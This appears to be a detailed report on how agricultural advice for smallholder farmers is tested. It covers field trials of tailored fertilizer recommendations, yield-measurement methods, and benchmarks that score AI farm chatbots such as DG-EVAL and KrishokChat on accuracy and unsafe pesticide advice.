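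Suri estimated how much hybrid seed would raise each household's yields, including those that didn't plant it. The average gain was 60%, but it was as high as 150% for some farmers and close to zero or negative for many. A small group with the highest potential gains never planted hybrids, mainly because they lived far from seed and fertilizer sellers. A larger group had good returns and planted hybrids every time. The households that kept switching in and out of hybrids gained almost nothing after costs, so a small change in price or supply was enough to make them switch.

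A chatbot that told all these farmers to plant hybrid maize would be right on average. The households that already planted it every year would learn nothing, and those far from a shop would need a supplier more than advice. The advice would mainly influence the remaining farmers, who had the least to gain.

Suri's estimated returns depend on a statistical model's assumptions about how farmers choose. Duflo and colleagues found that most farmers in Busia didn't use fertilizer even though half a teaspoon was profitable, partly because they found it hard to save money from harvest until the next planting. An evaluator therefore can't assume that either the official recommendation or the farmer's current practice is right without checking.

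### Whether tailored advice does better

Several trials have had mixed results when testing advice tailored to each field, which should help if the problem is that one recommendation doesn't fit every field.

Oyinbo and colleagues ran an experiment with 792 maize-growing households in 99 villages in northern Nigeria. They randomly assigned the villages to three groups. The first got the standard recommendation of 120 kg of nitrogen, 60 kg of phosphate and 60 kg of potash per hectare. In the second, extension agents used an app called Nutrient Expert to work out fertilizer needs and expected profits for each farmer's plot. The third got the same service plus information on how much maize prices had varied over the previous nine years.

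After two years, yields were about 9% higher in the group with tailored advice than in the group with the standard recommendation, but the researchers could not detect a gain in net revenue. In the group that also had price information, yields were 19% higher and net revenue 14% higher, or about $69 per hectare. Only this group clearly increased its fertilizer use, and only the wealthier half of households did so.

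It is less clear that tailoring caused these gains. In the first year, the app's average recommendation for the group without price information was 129 kg of nitrogen, 57 kg of phosphate and 56 kg of potash, almost the same as the standard one. The agents also gave both app groups, but not the comparison group, general advice on using fertilizer well, such as placing it beside each plant and splitting the nitrogen into several doses. Many more farmers began to do this. Part of the benefit may therefore have come from this general advice, and the trial could not separate its effect from that of tailoring.

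RiceAdvice, an app for rice farmers in Nigeria, produced similar gains. Arouna, Michler and colleagues (2021), in *One Size Fits All?*, found that its personalized advice alone raised yields by 7% and profits by 10%. They conclude that such services could help farmers without increasing the total amount of fertilizer they use.

Trials of advice based on soil tests have more often found no effect. *Soil tests, vouchers, and the limits of site-specific fertilizer recommendations* (Assefa, Atkinson and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 2,034 households in 113 villages in Malawi. Some households received a recommendation based on a test of their own soil, some received such a recommendation and a fertilizer voucher worth about $100, and some received neither. The recommendation alone had no detectable effect on fertilizer use or yields. Farmers who also received the voucher used about 30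 kg more fertilizer on the tested plot and harvested about a fifth more maize.

But farmers with vouchers spent them on much the same fertilizers that Malawi's subsidy programme supplies, whatever their soil test recommended. According to IFPRI's *Limits of site-specific fertilizer recommendations*, a summary by the same researchers, the tests called for potassium products for about two-thirds of households and lime for about a quarter. Farmers with vouchers applied almost none of the potassium products, and no household in any group applied lime. Hardly anyone tried what the soil tests recommended, so the trial can't show whether the tests were right.

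Farmers in Tanzania did follow such recommendations when they had the money. Assefa and colleagues describe an earlier trial there in an area where 92% of plots lacked sulfur. Among farmers who got only a voucher, 4% used ammonium sulfate, which supplies sulfur, compared with 50% of those who also got a recommendation. This is good evidence that local advice can change what farmers buy. But *Relaxing Credit and Information Constraints* (Tamim, Harou and colleagues, 2025) reports that when researchers returned in 2019, after the subsidy had ended, the gains in fertilizer use and yields had disappeared.

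In the Indian state of Bihar, *Confidence and information usage* found little evidence that recommendations for individual plots substantially changed fertilizer use. Farmers responded more when the change was cheap or free, such as applying the same fertilizer at a different time, and when they were less sure of their own judgement. In a Malawi trial, *The impact of site-specific soil-test-based extension advice* (2025) likewise found that farmers given site-specific advice used more manure, dug in more crop residues and planted more legumes among their maize. Assefa and colleagues note that the advice did not change their use of commercial fertilizer.

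They also cite an Ethiopian trial in which soil-test advice alone did raise fertilizer use and yields. They report a more basic objection from the agronomists Schut and Giller, who argue that soil varies so much within a field, and the tests are so imprecise, that precise recommendations for each field may not be possible. Simpler tools can avoid part of this problem. In Bangladesh, farmers who learned to judge when rice needed urea by comparing its leaves with a printed colour chart used 8% less urea without losing yield.

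These trials mostly measured whether tailored advice helped. They say much less about how often blanket advice did harm, since many farmers ignored it.

### Tests of AI advisers

The first well-known test came soon after ChatGPT's release. Tzachor, Devare and colleagues asked ChatGPT for advice on growing cassava in Nigeria, including how to control weeds, and published the results in *Nature Food* as *Large language models and agricultural extension services* (2023).

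Two later accounts describe the answers differently. *GPT's inaccuracies in agriculture could lead to crop losses and food crises* (2024), a press release from Tzachor's university, reports that ChatGPT recommended applying herbicides at the wrong time, which would have damaged the crop. Three of the researchers, Koo, Devare and King, write in *Can we trust AI to generate agricultural extension advisories?* that the answers were "not technically inaccurate", but were too general, with no practices for specific growth stages, or too expensive for a small farmer to follow.

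The accounts may differ less than they seem to, because an answer that recommends a herbicide without mentioning the growth stage is vague, yet a farmer who follows it immediately may still ruin her cassava. Koo and colleagues call the test a "quick experiment", so it gives no useful error rate, and the models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are long out of date. The test is still a useful early example of how ordinary advice can become dangerous when it omits a local detail.

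Newer tests concentrate on particular countries and languages. Fanuel and colleagues in North Carolina built a system that searches only vetted material from local extension services. On 160 questions about 12 areas of farming, it produced 10% to 20% fewer hallucinations than leading AI systems. Searching local material should help with planting dates and regional rules, but it would not have distinguished between the neighbouring farmers in Morogoro.

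*BhashaBench V1* (2025) tests models on knowledge specific to India, including farming. One model answered 76% of the legal questions correctly but only 60% of those on Ayurveda, a traditional system of medicine. A good score in one Indian subject is therefore weak evidence of local knowledge in another. *KrishokChat* (2026) tests farm advice in Bengali, including advice on chemicals. It uses a language model to rate each answer's safety from 1 to 5, partly on whether the answer avoids unapproved or risky advice. A developer can't tell from this single rating whether an answer named a banned product or gave a dangerous dose of a legal one.

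Li and colleagues built Pezego to check such details for farmers in Ghana. The system turns each question into a search of a pesticide database, drafts an answer, and then separately checks that the product is registered, that it suits the crop's growth stage, and that the dose is right. An extension officer reviews each new draft before the farmer sees it.

Pezego can also reuse an answer that an officer has already approved, but only if the crop, pest and growth stage match exactly and a combined score reaches 0.83. That score gives location a weight of 0.6 and the similarity of the described damage a weight of 0.4. Even if the damage is identical, the location score must therefore be at least (0.83 − 0.4) / 0.6, or about 0.72 out of 1, which prevents the system from reusing an answer from a distant district just because the symptoms sound the same.

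Pezego answered 1,240 simulated questions, and 94% of its answers passed every safety rule. With a smaller open model, 86% passed. A language model marked the answers, after the researchers had compared its judgements with those of human experts. The rules cover what is legal and safe to apply, so an answer could pass them all and still recommend a spray that costs more than the crop it saves is worth.

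An evaluator can look for local errors by asking the same question twice with one detail changed, such as the district, the age of the crop or the price of maize. If the change should alter the advice but the adviser gives the same answer both times, at least one answer is wrong. The evaluator can also leave the detail out, as a farmer might, and see whether the adviser asks for it before recommending anything.

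## How agronomists establish the right answer for a place

Changing one detail in a question can show an evaluator that one of two answers is wrong, but not which one. To find out, she needs ground truth, meaning the best available record of what is right in a place. Its sources rank roughly from expert opinion at the bottom, through official manuals and trials on research stations, to trials on farmers' own fields at the top. Each step up usually costs more and gets closer to the conditions a farmer faces.

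An agronomist can answer in minutes and allow for details that no manual covers, but she may know little about the crop or district in question. A manual usually reflects the judgement of several specialists, which protects against one person's mistakes, but it is slow to change and often gives one recommendation for a whole country. On a research station, scientists control everything except the seed or treatment they are testing, so they learn what it can do when little else goes wrong. Kenya's official fertilizer package for maize did well in such trials but lost money on ordinary farms.

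The ladder is for questions about what grows well and what pays. Other questions have different authorities. For example, the current official register settles whether a pesticide is legal, regardless of how good the harvest is.

### Finding out what a field lacks

In a nutrient omission trial, agronomists give one plot all the main nutrients and leave out a different nutrient on each of several neighbouring plots. If the crop yields much less without phosphorus, the soil was short of phosphorus. *Understanding variability in crop response to fertilizer and amendments in sub-Saharan Africa* (Kihara, Nziguheba and colleagues, 2016) reports such trials on 310 fields in Kenya, Malawi, Mali, Nigeria and Tanzania. A typical field had ten plots, each 5 metres by 5. Two got no fertilizer, two got nitrogen, phosphorus and potassium, and three got only two of those nutrients. The other three got all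 three nutrients plus manure, lime or a mixture of further nutrients such as sulfur and zinc.

The researchers then grouped 192 maize fields by how the crop had responded. On about 35% of the fields, the maize needed mainly nitrogen and phosphorus, and on 11% mainly nitrogen. On 28% it responded weakly, and on about 25% nothing made much difference. Some of these unresponsive fields were already fertile and produced 4 to 5 tonnes per hectare. Others produced less than 2 tonnes whatever the researchers added. A farmer with either kind of unresponsive field would waste most of the money she spent following a standard fertilizer recommendation.

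An omission trial needs many plots, trained staff and at least one season. It identifies the missing nutrient but not the most profitable dose, because researchers apply generous amounts. Kihara and colleagues excluded 70 of the 310 fields from their analysis because of drought, harvesting mistakes or damage by animals. Excluding them makes sense for diagnosing soils, but results from the remaining fields overstate what a farmer can expect.

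To find the best dose, agronomists apply different amounts of fertilizer to neighbouring plots, as Duflo and colleagues did with their teaspoons. They can then calculate the point at which another kilogram no longer pays for itself. The result holds only for the prices they use and the weather they had. Repeating the trial the next year tests the doses under different weather, but fertilizer left in the soil can distort the second year's results. In *Yield Response and Nutrient Use Efficiencies under Different Fertilizer Applications in Maize*, researchers in Ethiopia avoided this by marking out new plots in the same fields.

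A soil test is quicker because nobody has to grow a crop. A technician mixes soil from several points in the field, and a laboratory measures its acidity and nutrients. This can reveal a serious problem before planting, but it is a poor guide to how much fertilizer will increase the harvest. In western Kenya, soil properties explained only 6% to 7% of the variation in what crops gained from fertilizer (Laajaj, Macours and colleagues, 2020, *Reconciling yield gains in agronomic trials with returns under African smallholder conditions*). A basic test for nitrogen, phosphorus and potassium can also miss the nutrient that matters. Kihara and colleagues found that the poor, unresponsive fields differed from the others most strikingly in their low manganese, copper and boron.

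### Why gains shrink outside trials

Even a trial on a farmer's own land can overstate what she would gain on her own. Laajaj and colleagues measured this gap using trials by the International Institute of Tropical Agriculture in 48 Kenyan villages. In each village, researchers asked a community meeting to nominate five good farmers, which is a common way to recruit for trials. They then chose five more at random from a list of households.

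The analysis covers 336 farmers who grew maize or soybean over three seasons, on small plots with and without a fertilizer package that agronomists had chosen for the area. The researchers supplied the inputs and led the planting, fertilizing and harvesting. The farmers prepared and weeded the land, and a local contact visited every week to check that they had done so.

To measure the gap, Laajaj and colleagues estimated how the gain from fertilizer varied with weeding, soil and the farmer's circumstances, then predicted the gain under the conditions they had observed on ordinary farmers' other fields. Asking other farmers to use the package as they normally would could have skewed the result, because a farmer who has been asked to grow something for researchers may choose a different field or take more care. The table shows the value of the extra harvest for each dollar spent on the package.

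| Method of calculation | Maize | Soybean |
|---|---|---|
| Usual agronomic method | $3.90 | $12.50 |
| Counting failed plots and missing plants | $4.00 | $6.30 |
| Also adjusting for ordinary farm conditions | $4.20 | $0.60 |

The soybean package went from an outstanding investment to a loss, while the maize package remained profitable.

The first adjustment concerns crops that failed. Agronomists sometimes leave out plots with no harvest and scale up the yields of plots with gaps in the rows, to learn what the treatment can do. Scaling up made a large difference for soybean, where a third of the plants were missing on average. For maize, it had hidden a benefit of the package, since plots with fertilizer kept about 91% of their plants and plots without it only 79%. The fertilizer may have helped by reducing *Striga*, a parasitic weed.

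Farmers also managed the trial plots better than their other fields, and adjusting for this lowered the estimated gains for both crops. The plots they offered for the trials tended to have poorer soil and more *Striga*. On more typical fields, the predicted gain was higher for maize and lower for soybean. Differences in farmers' wealth and skills had little further effect.

After all the adjustments, the package covered its cost for about 85% of maize growers but only 47% of soybean growers. These figures leave out labour, which tends to cost more on fertilized plots, so the true shares are probably lower.

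Farmers who drop out can distort the results further. About two-thirds of the maize growers and 59% of the soybean growers missed at least one season, and they had gained less from the package than those who stayed. Analyzing only the farmers who completed all three seasons would have overstated the gain by 28% for maize and 64% for soybean.

Agronomists know that trials overstate what farmers will gain. To correct for this, some assume that farmers will get 5% to 30% less than the potential yield, or recommend only packages that return at least twice their cost. Neither rule would have worked here, because the soybean package would have passed easily, and a discount large enough to reject it would also have rejected the maize package. The figure of 60 cents is less certain than the direction of the change. The statistical model explained only about a fifth to a quarter of the variation in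 gains, and it assumes that farmers would manage the package about as well as the best of their other fields, though some might take more care with expensive fertilizer.

A trial with Ethiopian wheat growers also found modest results on ordinary farms. According to *The impact of the use of new technologies on farmers’ wheat yield*, farmers who received a full package of support harvested 2.92 tonnes per hectare, against 2.73 for the comparison group, while treated plots in agronomic trials averaged 4.9.

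### Measuring the harvest

All these comparisons depend on knowing how much a plot produced. The cheapest method is to ask the farmer. A more objective method is the crop cut, in which a technician marks out a small area at random, often 4 metres by 4 metres, then harvests it and weighs the crop.

Desiere and Jolliffe (2018), in *Land productivity and plot size*, used Ethiopia's national household survey to compare farmers' own reports of their harvests with crop cuts. They were investigating why small plots seem to produce more per hectare than large ones, an old puzzle in development economics. The pattern was strong in the farmers' reports but disappeared in the crop cuts. Desiere and Jolliffe concluded that farmers overstate harvests from small plots and understate those from larger ones.

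An earlier version, *The inverse productivity size relationship* (Desiere, 2016), describes the survey, which had 5,920 usable crop cuts from 19 crops. Farmers reported their harvests on average two and a half to three months later. According to those reports, median maize yields fell from over 2,000 kg per hectare on the smallest quarter of plots to about 1,000 kg on the largest quarter. But in the crop cuts, yields rose with plot size.

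Some of the difference is real, because families put more labour into harvesting small plots and leave less of the crop behind. Desiere found that this explained only part of the pattern. His best estimate is that farmers over-reported by 40% to 100% on plots of 100 square metres, and under-reported by 10% to 35% on plots of 3,000 square metres. He could not explain the misreporting, though rounding matters more on a small plot.

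This error could make useless advice look very effective. A cautious farmer might try a chatbot's suggestion on 100 square metres and farm her other 3,000 as usual. If the advice has no effect, both plots might yield 2,000 kg per hectare, which is 20 kg from the small plot and 600 kg from the large one. If she over-reports the small plot's harvest by 50% and under-reports the large plot's by 25%, she will report 30 kg and 450 kg. The evaluator will calculate yields of 3,000 and 1,500 kg per hectare and conclude that the advice doubled the yield.

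Crop cuts have errors of their own. Kosmowski, Chamberlin and colleagues (2021), in *How accurate are yield estimates from crop cuts?*, tested several methods on 237 Ethiopian maize plots, then had teams of 12 to 20 labourers harvest each plot completely. In the table, a correlation of 1 would mean that a method ranked the plots in the same order as the full harvest.

| Method | Minutes per plot | Average yield, tonnes per hectare | Correlation with full harvest |
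|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer's prediction before harvest | 1 | 5.2 | 0.29 |
| One 4 m square at the centre | 14 | over 6.8 | 0.55 |
| One 4 m square placed at random | 28 | 5.9 | 0.63 |
| A random eighth of the plot | 27, plus hired labour | 5.9 | 0.81 |
| Full harvest | 218, plus hired labour | 6.0 | 1 |

Placing the square at the centre saved time but overstated the average by about 15%, perhaps because maize grows less well near the edges. Farmers' predictions were fairly close on average, but they were a poor guide to which plots had done well, so they would be little help in finding out which farmers had lost.

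Satellites can cover far more plots than ground measurement can. *Eyes in the sky, boots on the ground* compares satellite yield estimates with several ground measurements in Uganda. But researchers need field data to build the models that estimate yields from satellite images, and *Field Data Collection Methods Strongly Affect Satellite-Based Crop Yield Estimation* shows that the choice of field method affects how well those models work.

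Farmers may also be mistaken about what they planted. *Estimating the direct and indirect effects of improved seed adoption on yields* (2025) used DNA tests of seed in Ethiopia and found that some farmers were growing improved maize without knowing it. Relying on farmers' own accounts made improved seed look less productive than it was, because some harvests recorded as unimproved came from improved seed.

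### Asking farmers to rank three varieties

Farmers can often tell which of several plots did best without weighing anything. The tricot method, short for "triadic comparison of technology options", relies on this ability. *The tricot approach* (de Sousa, van Etten and colleagues, 2024) reviews 12 years of its use, mostly for choosing crop varieties. Each farmer gets seed of three varieties from a larger set, without being told their names, and grows them side by side. She then picks the best and the worst for yield, drought tolerance and other traits. Because different farmers get different but overlapping sets of three, researchers can combine the answers into a ranking of all the varieties.

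A tricot trial of 12 varieties, in which each farmer compares only three, typically needs about 150 farms, so that around 37 farmers judge each variety. That is enough to detect large differences in one season but not small ones. In Rwanda, de Sousa and colleagues compared the cost of tricot with that of a conventional trial, in which every farm grows every variety. A tricot plot gives less information because each farmer sees fewer varieties. After adjusting for this, tricot cost $4.45 per plot and the conventional trial $6.10.

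The method is well suited to finding what works locally because farmers manage the plots themselves and enough of them take part to cover many conditions. In Ghana, 1,268 farmers compared 17 sweet potato varieties, and the researchers could match varieties to areas by the length of dry spells and hot periods. Individual farmers' judgements are not very reliable, but in Honduras the combined answers of many farmers agreed reasonably well with breeders' assessments.

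The main weakness of ranks is that they don't measure how much each variety produced. The best variety might have produced 2% more than the others or twice as much, and *Estimating on-farm genotypic performance and variability using ranking data* notes that farmers may not declare a tie. An evaluator can't work out profit from ranks alone, so someone has to weigh the harvest on at least some of the farms. All three varieties could also be worse than the one the farmer already grows. Farmers in Nigeria spotted this problem and proposed planting their own variety next to the three test plots, and the researchers adopted the idea.

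### Checking a diagnosis

Evaluators usually ask specialists to look at the plant or a photograph to check whether a chatbot has identified a disease correctly, because field trials can't show this. Finding out how far the specialists can be trusted requires laboratory tests of the same leaves. Mrisho, Mbilinyi and colleagues (2020), in *Accuracy of a Smartphone-Based Object Detection Model, PlantVillage Nuru*, used this check in a study of an app that diagnoses cassava diseases. Two specialists examined leaves from 75 plants, and a laboratory tested the leaves for the genetic material of the viruses that cause the two main diseases.

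Such tests require equipment and trained staff, which makes them impractical for everyday use in villages, but an evaluator could afford them for a few hundred test cases. A farmer wants to know what is wrong with a plant, while the tests show only whether it carries the viruses the laboratory looked for. They can detect a virus in a plant that has no visible symptoms, and they can't confirm mite damage or a nutrient shortage.

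For the main comparison, Mrisho and colleagues used 170 photographs of leaves and treated the agreed diagnosis of ten specialists as correct. The app matched that diagnosis 65% of the time, extension agents 40% to 58%, and farmers 18% to 31%. In a separate field test, the app agreed with specialists more often when it examined six leaves per plant instead of one. Because these figures measure agreement with specialists, an app could score well even if it mistook one disease for another, as long as the specialists all made the same mistake.

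### Whether agreement among experts is enough

Most tests of farm chatbots treat an answer as right if experts agree on it. There is a good argument for this. If nine agronomists each have an 80% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. Experts can also consider almost any question a farmer might ask before the planting season is over.

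The calculation fails if the experts make the same mistakes. Agronomists in one country often attend the same colleges and use the same manuals. If all nine learned an outdated fertilizer dose, they will agree on it, and the evaluator will have no sign that it is wrong. Such a panel could easily have approved Kenya's official maize package.

Defenders of expert panels can reply that most questions have no practical alternative. Ten crops in 20 zones, with five common decisions for each crop, would require 1,000 trials, and new varieties and prices would soon make some of them obsolete. Existing trials fall far short of that. *Fertilizer response and nitrogen use efficiency in African smallholder maize farms* found 503 publications on fertilizer experiments with maize on smallholder farms, but only 71 met its criteria. They supplied 202 observations from Kenya, two from Rwanda and one from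 Benin. Even the large historical collection of fertilizer trials used for maize in *Affordable Nutrient Solutions for Improved Food Security as Evidenced by Crop Trials* (van der Velde, See and colleagues, 2013) had only 1,358 locations across sub-Saharan Africa and South America.

The reply is correct about cost, but that doesn't make the experts right. How far to trust them depends on whether they find out when they are wrong. A plant pathologist who sees hundreds of diseased leaves and gets laboratory results for some of them can learn from her mistakes. An agronomist who recommends a fertilizer dose rarely sees the farmer's accounts after the harvest. Expert agreement is therefore better evidence about common pests than about what pays. *Economic incentives to use fertilizer on maize under differing agro-ecological conditions* notes that few studies of fertilizer in Burkina Faso use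 data from farm households. Field experiments leave out much of what determines whether fertilizer is worth buying for a household.

Evaluators can learn more from a panel if each expert answers alone and says what the answer is based on, including where and when any trial took place. If nine answers all rely on one manual from the 1990s, they count as one piece of evidence. Field trials can then focus on answers for which the experts have no recent local results and which either reach many farmers or would do serious harm if wrong.

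### Testing an adviser's recommendations on farms

There is a precedent for testing a digital adviser's subject matter on this scale. For Nutrient Expert, the app in Oyinbo and colleagues' Nigerian trial, *Science-based decision support for formulating crop fertilizer recommendations in sub-Saharan Africa* reports omission trials in farmers' maize fields at 423 sites in Nigeria, 148 in Ethiopia and 300 in Tanzania. Those trials supplied the data for the app's recommendations. An evaluator who wants to check advice that a chatbot already gives could proceed as follows:

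1. List the recommendations that the adviser gives most often in each farming zone. Add rarer ones that could destroy a crop or cost a large part of a season's income.
2. Check every pesticide recommendation against the official register and the product label. Advice that fails has already been shown to be wrong, and no farmer should be asked to try it.
3. Choose farmers at random in each zone. On each farm, mark out two neighbouring plots of equal size and decide by lot which one follows the advice. The farmer manages the other in her usual way.
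4. Give her the advice as the adviser would, and let her do the work. Agree beforehand to compensate her if the advice loses money.
5. Record what she spends on each plot, including labour, and weigh both harvests. Count a failed plot as a harvest of zero, and keep track of farmers who drop out.
6. Compare profits as well as yields, and report how many farmers lost money as well as the average. Repeat the trial in other seasons, since all the farms in a zone share the same weather.

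The number of farms depends on how much yields vary. On the Ethiopian maize plots that Sida, Chamberlin and colleagues (2021), in *Implications of intra-plot heterogeneity for yield estimation accuracy*, studied, the standard deviation of yields between fields was 39% to 51% of the average, depending on how the researchers measured them. The following example uses 45% and an invented average yield of 2,000 kg per hectare, which gives a standard deviation of 900 kg. It assumes that the difference between two plots on the same farm varies by the same amount. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, at the usual 5% level of significance, the formula is:

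*farms needed = 7.84 × (standard deviation of the difference ÷ difference to detect)²*

To detect an extra 300 kg per hectare, the evaluator needs 7.84 × (900 ÷ 300)², or about 71 farms. This may be too few, because Sida and colleagues found that yields often varied more within a field than between fields, so neighbouring plots may not be very alike. If they are no more alike than plots on different farms, the trial needs 141 farms.

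A gain in profit is much harder to detect. At $0.25 per kg, the extra 300 kg is worth $75. If following the advice costs an extra $50, the farmer gains only $25 per hectare. Even if costs are the same on every farm, the standard deviation in money is 900 × $0.25, or $225. Detecting a gain of $25 takes 7.84 × (225 ÷ 25)², or about 635 farms, which is about nine times as many as a trial needs to detect the gain in yield.

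With 71 farms, the evaluator could still reliably detect an average loss of $75 per hectare, which would catch the most damaging advice. She would recruit 90 to allow for a fifth of the farmers dropping out. One trial would cost $3,600, at an invented $40 per farm for inputs, visits, weighing and compensation. Testing ten recommendations in each of four zones would cost $144,000 a season, or about 14 cents per user for a service with a million users.

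## Measuring how often an adviser's answers are wrong

Field trials can check a few dozen recommendations, but a heavily used adviser gives thousands of different ones. To estimate how many are wrong, evaluators run an offline test. Before farmers depend on the adviser, they ask it a fixed set of questions and compare its replies with reference answers that experts have written or approved. Minkoff, Balasubramanian and colleagues reviewed the existing tests of farm advisers and found no widely accepted method, so scores from different tests are hard to compare.

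### Questions, reference answers and severity grades

The test questions should come from farmers, since agronomists tend to ask tidier ones. Digital Green grouped the questions farmers had sent to FarmerChat and found that about a fifth of the question types made up 70% of the volume. It prioritized those types when collecting expert answers, which is sensible for improving a service. A test also needs the rarer types, which make up the other 30%. An adviser probably does worse on them because its documents and training cover them less well. An evaluator can draw a random sample of farmers' questions, then add more on risky subjects.

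Experts can write reference answers from scratch, as agronomists in Kenya and India did for the 114 questions that Collis and colleagues used. They can also correct a language model's drafts. Digital Green's team of four reviewers has produced nearly 12,000 reference answers for Bihar this way. Correcting drafts is faster, but a reviewer may notice a wrong statement more easily than a missing one, so the reference answers may have the same gaps as the drafts.

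Experts also disagree. When two of Digital Green's reviewers scored the same answer, they agreed over 90% of the time on doses and other quantities, but less often on matters such as timing or whether to use organic or chemical methods. Sometimes several answers are valid, or the right one depends on facts missing from the question. Collis and colleagues found it hard to write a non-trivial question with a single right answer, because the answer depends on what the farmer grew before, how much fertilizer she has already applied and what she can afford. Testers can include those facts in the question, or leave them out and give credit to an adviser that asks for them.

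Evaluators also need to grade the wrong answers by what would happen if a farmer followed them. A simple scale could look like this:

| Grade | Likely result for the farmer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Little or no loss | Blames a fungus for mite damage but suggests no treatment |
| Costly | Some wasted money or lost yield | Recommends a full teaspoon of fertilizer where half a teaspoon pays best |
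| Severe | A lost crop, poisoning, or the loss of a large part of a season's income | Recommends a maize herbicide for sorghum |

Most published schemes don't grade wrong answers by how much damage they would do. In Digital Green's method, a contradiction is "high" when two statements conflict directly, such as "water daily" and "avoid daily watering", whether or not the mistake would do much damage. The minor and severe tiers in *KrishokChat*, the Bengali question set, describe how risky the farmer's request is. *Fine-Tuning General-Purpose Large Language Models for Agricultural Applications* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists high-risk subjects, including pesticide doses, food safety, extreme weather and spending on inputs. The list is useful for choosing questions, but agronomists still have to judge how much damage each wrong answer would do.

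### Scoring one answer fact by fact

*Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* describes DG-EVAL, Digital Green's scoring method. DG-EVAL rates how specific, conversational and relevant a reply is, then compares the reply with a reference answer, which is the only step that tests whether the advice is right.

One of the paper's own examples can serve as the reference answer. It tells a rice farmer to apply 120 kg of urea per hectare in two doses, at 21 and 45 days after transplanting, and to make sure the soil is moist first. Suppose an adviser replies: "Use 300 kg of urea per hectare, in two doses. Give the first dose three weeks after transplanting. Weed the field beforehand." (This reply is invented.)

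A language model first splits the reference answer into five atomic facts and the reply into four, each making a single claim. The model then identifies which facts in the two texts mean the same thing, even if the wording differs, and which conflict.

| Reference answer | Adviser's reply | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 120 kg of urea per hectare | 300 kg per hectare | Contradiction |
| Two doses | Two doses | Match |
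| First dose after 21 days | First dose after three weeks | Match |
| Second dose after 45 days | – | Missing |
| Moist soil | – | Missing |
| – | Weed beforehand | No match |

Recall is the share of the reference facts that the reply contains, here 2 out of 5, or 40%. Precision is the share of the reply's facts that match the reference answer, here 2 out of 4, or 50%. A separate check flags the dose as a serious contradiction because it is more than twice the recommended amount.

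In this example, the sensible tip about weeding lowers precision as much as the dangerous dose does, and removing either one would raise it to 67%. Precision is therefore not the share of the advice that is correct, although it is easy to misread that way. Only the contradiction check distinguishes the tip from the dose.

### What Digital Green found

The main experiment tested GPT-4o Mini, a small OpenAI model, with and without fine-tuning (further training for a particular task) on examples from Digital Green's reviewed answers. On 1,197 questions not used in training, fine-tuning raised recall from 26.2% to 50.3% and lowered precision from 64.3% to 53.3%. Reference answers contained about nine facts on average, so a typical reply went from including two or three of them to four or five. Precision fell partly because the fine-tuned model wrote longer replies, and more of what it added had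 no match in the reference answers.

The improvement in recall is large, but some of it may come from the model learning which points the reviewers usually include, because the same review process supplied both the training examples and the reference answers. In a separate comparison, agronomists who didn't know which model had written each reply preferred the fine-tuned model's in 203 of 308 cases. They had to pick one even if they saw no difference, which may exaggerate the preference.

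The result most relevant to harm is much weaker. On 200 pesticide questions, about 3 replies from the fine-tuned system contradicted the reference answers, compared with about 6 from the untuned models. The fine-tuned system also used a second model to rewrite the facts in friendlier language and add safety precautions, so any improvement could have come from the fine-tuning or the second model.

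The difference could easily be due to chance. If each of the nine contradictions was equally likely to come from the fine-tuned system or the untuned models, a split at least as uneven as 6 to 3 would occur about half the time. Comparing the replies question by question would not make the result convincing either. Even if the fine-tuned system failed only on questions that the untuned models also got wrong, the untuned models would have just three extra failures and the fine-tuned system none. A split that uneven happens by chance one time in four.

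Suppose the true rates were 1.5% and 3%. By the same standard as for the field trials, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the test would need:

*7.84 × (0.015 × 0.985 + 0.03 × 0.97) ÷ 0.015² ≈ 1,530 questions for each system*

Digital Green calls the result preliminary and says it needs a larger test.

### Whether missing facts matter more than wrong ones

Digital Green accepts the loss of precision, arguing that leaving out a safety precaution or a dose is riskier than including a slightly imprecise recommendation. That is true, but it compares a serious omission with a mild error. The paper's example of a serious contradiction is a reply that recommends 5 ml of the insecticide imidacloprid per litre of water instead of 0.5 ml, which is far more dangerous than failing to mention that the soil should be moist.

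Wrong facts are probably worse than missing ones in most cases, because a farmer can often see when something is missing. If the reply names a product but gives no dose, she knows to read the label or ask someone, but she has no reason to check a dose that is wrong. The exception is a missing condition that she wouldn't know to ask about, such as the growth stage at which a herbicide is safe.

Recall doesn't show which kind of fact is missing. A reply could include eight of nine facts and leave out the warning not to spray while bees are feeding. Experts could mark which facts in each reference answer a farmer needs to stay safe. The evaluator could then report how many replies omit at least one of these facts, and how many contain a severe error.

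### Results from newer tests

GPT-4o Mini is an old model, and newer ones do very well on some tests. In January 2026 the University of Illinois released AI AgriBench, a set of 416 questions drawn from American extension material, according to the Center for Digital Agriculture's *Building Trust in AI Agronomy Through Transparent Benchmarking* (2026). Several systems scored above 95% for accuracy, and over half scored above 90%. Agronomists also rated the replies to the 114 questions from Kenya and India very highly, with no statistically significant differences between models.

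AI AgriBench leaves out much of what a smallholder needs. Its technical account, *AI-AgriBench*, says that a language model wrote the questions and answers from documents and was told to avoid references to particular regions. This version also excludes choosing seed, choosing products, and any decision that depends on data about the farm. A model could score 100% and still give a lot of advice that is wrong for the farmer's area. Adding a search of farm documents didn't significantly improve accuracy, perhaps because the models already knew the general agronomy the questions covered.

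*KrishokChat* is closer to what smallholders ask about and much harder. It contains 85,979 questions in standard Bengali and five dialects, based on 284 official publications from Bangladesh. One part covers treatments, such as which chemical to use and how much. The researchers put 346 of these questions to each model, first alone and then with the passage that contained the answer. They checked the chemicals and doses in each reply against the passage.

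| Model | Correct, question only | Unsupported chemical or dose, question only | Correct, with passage | Unsupported chemical or dose, with passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-FL | 44% | 16% | 52% | 5% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 39% | 10% | 54% | 4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 33% | 9% | 50% | 7% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 12% | 2% | 31% | 5% |

LLaMA, the smallest of these models, rarely invented anything when given only the question, because it usually recommended no treatment. Giving the other three models the passage reduced unsupported chemicals and doses but did not eliminate them. The models always received the correct passage, so this test shows how they perform when retrieval works perfectly.

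The figures for correct answers probably understate how often the advice was useful. A reply counted as correct only if it matched the chemical, the amount and the unit exactly, so a model that named an active ingredient instead of a product got no credit. One experimental version scored 0% although it identified chemicals about as well as several of the others. An unsupported chemical may also be a legitimate treatment that the passage doesn't mention.

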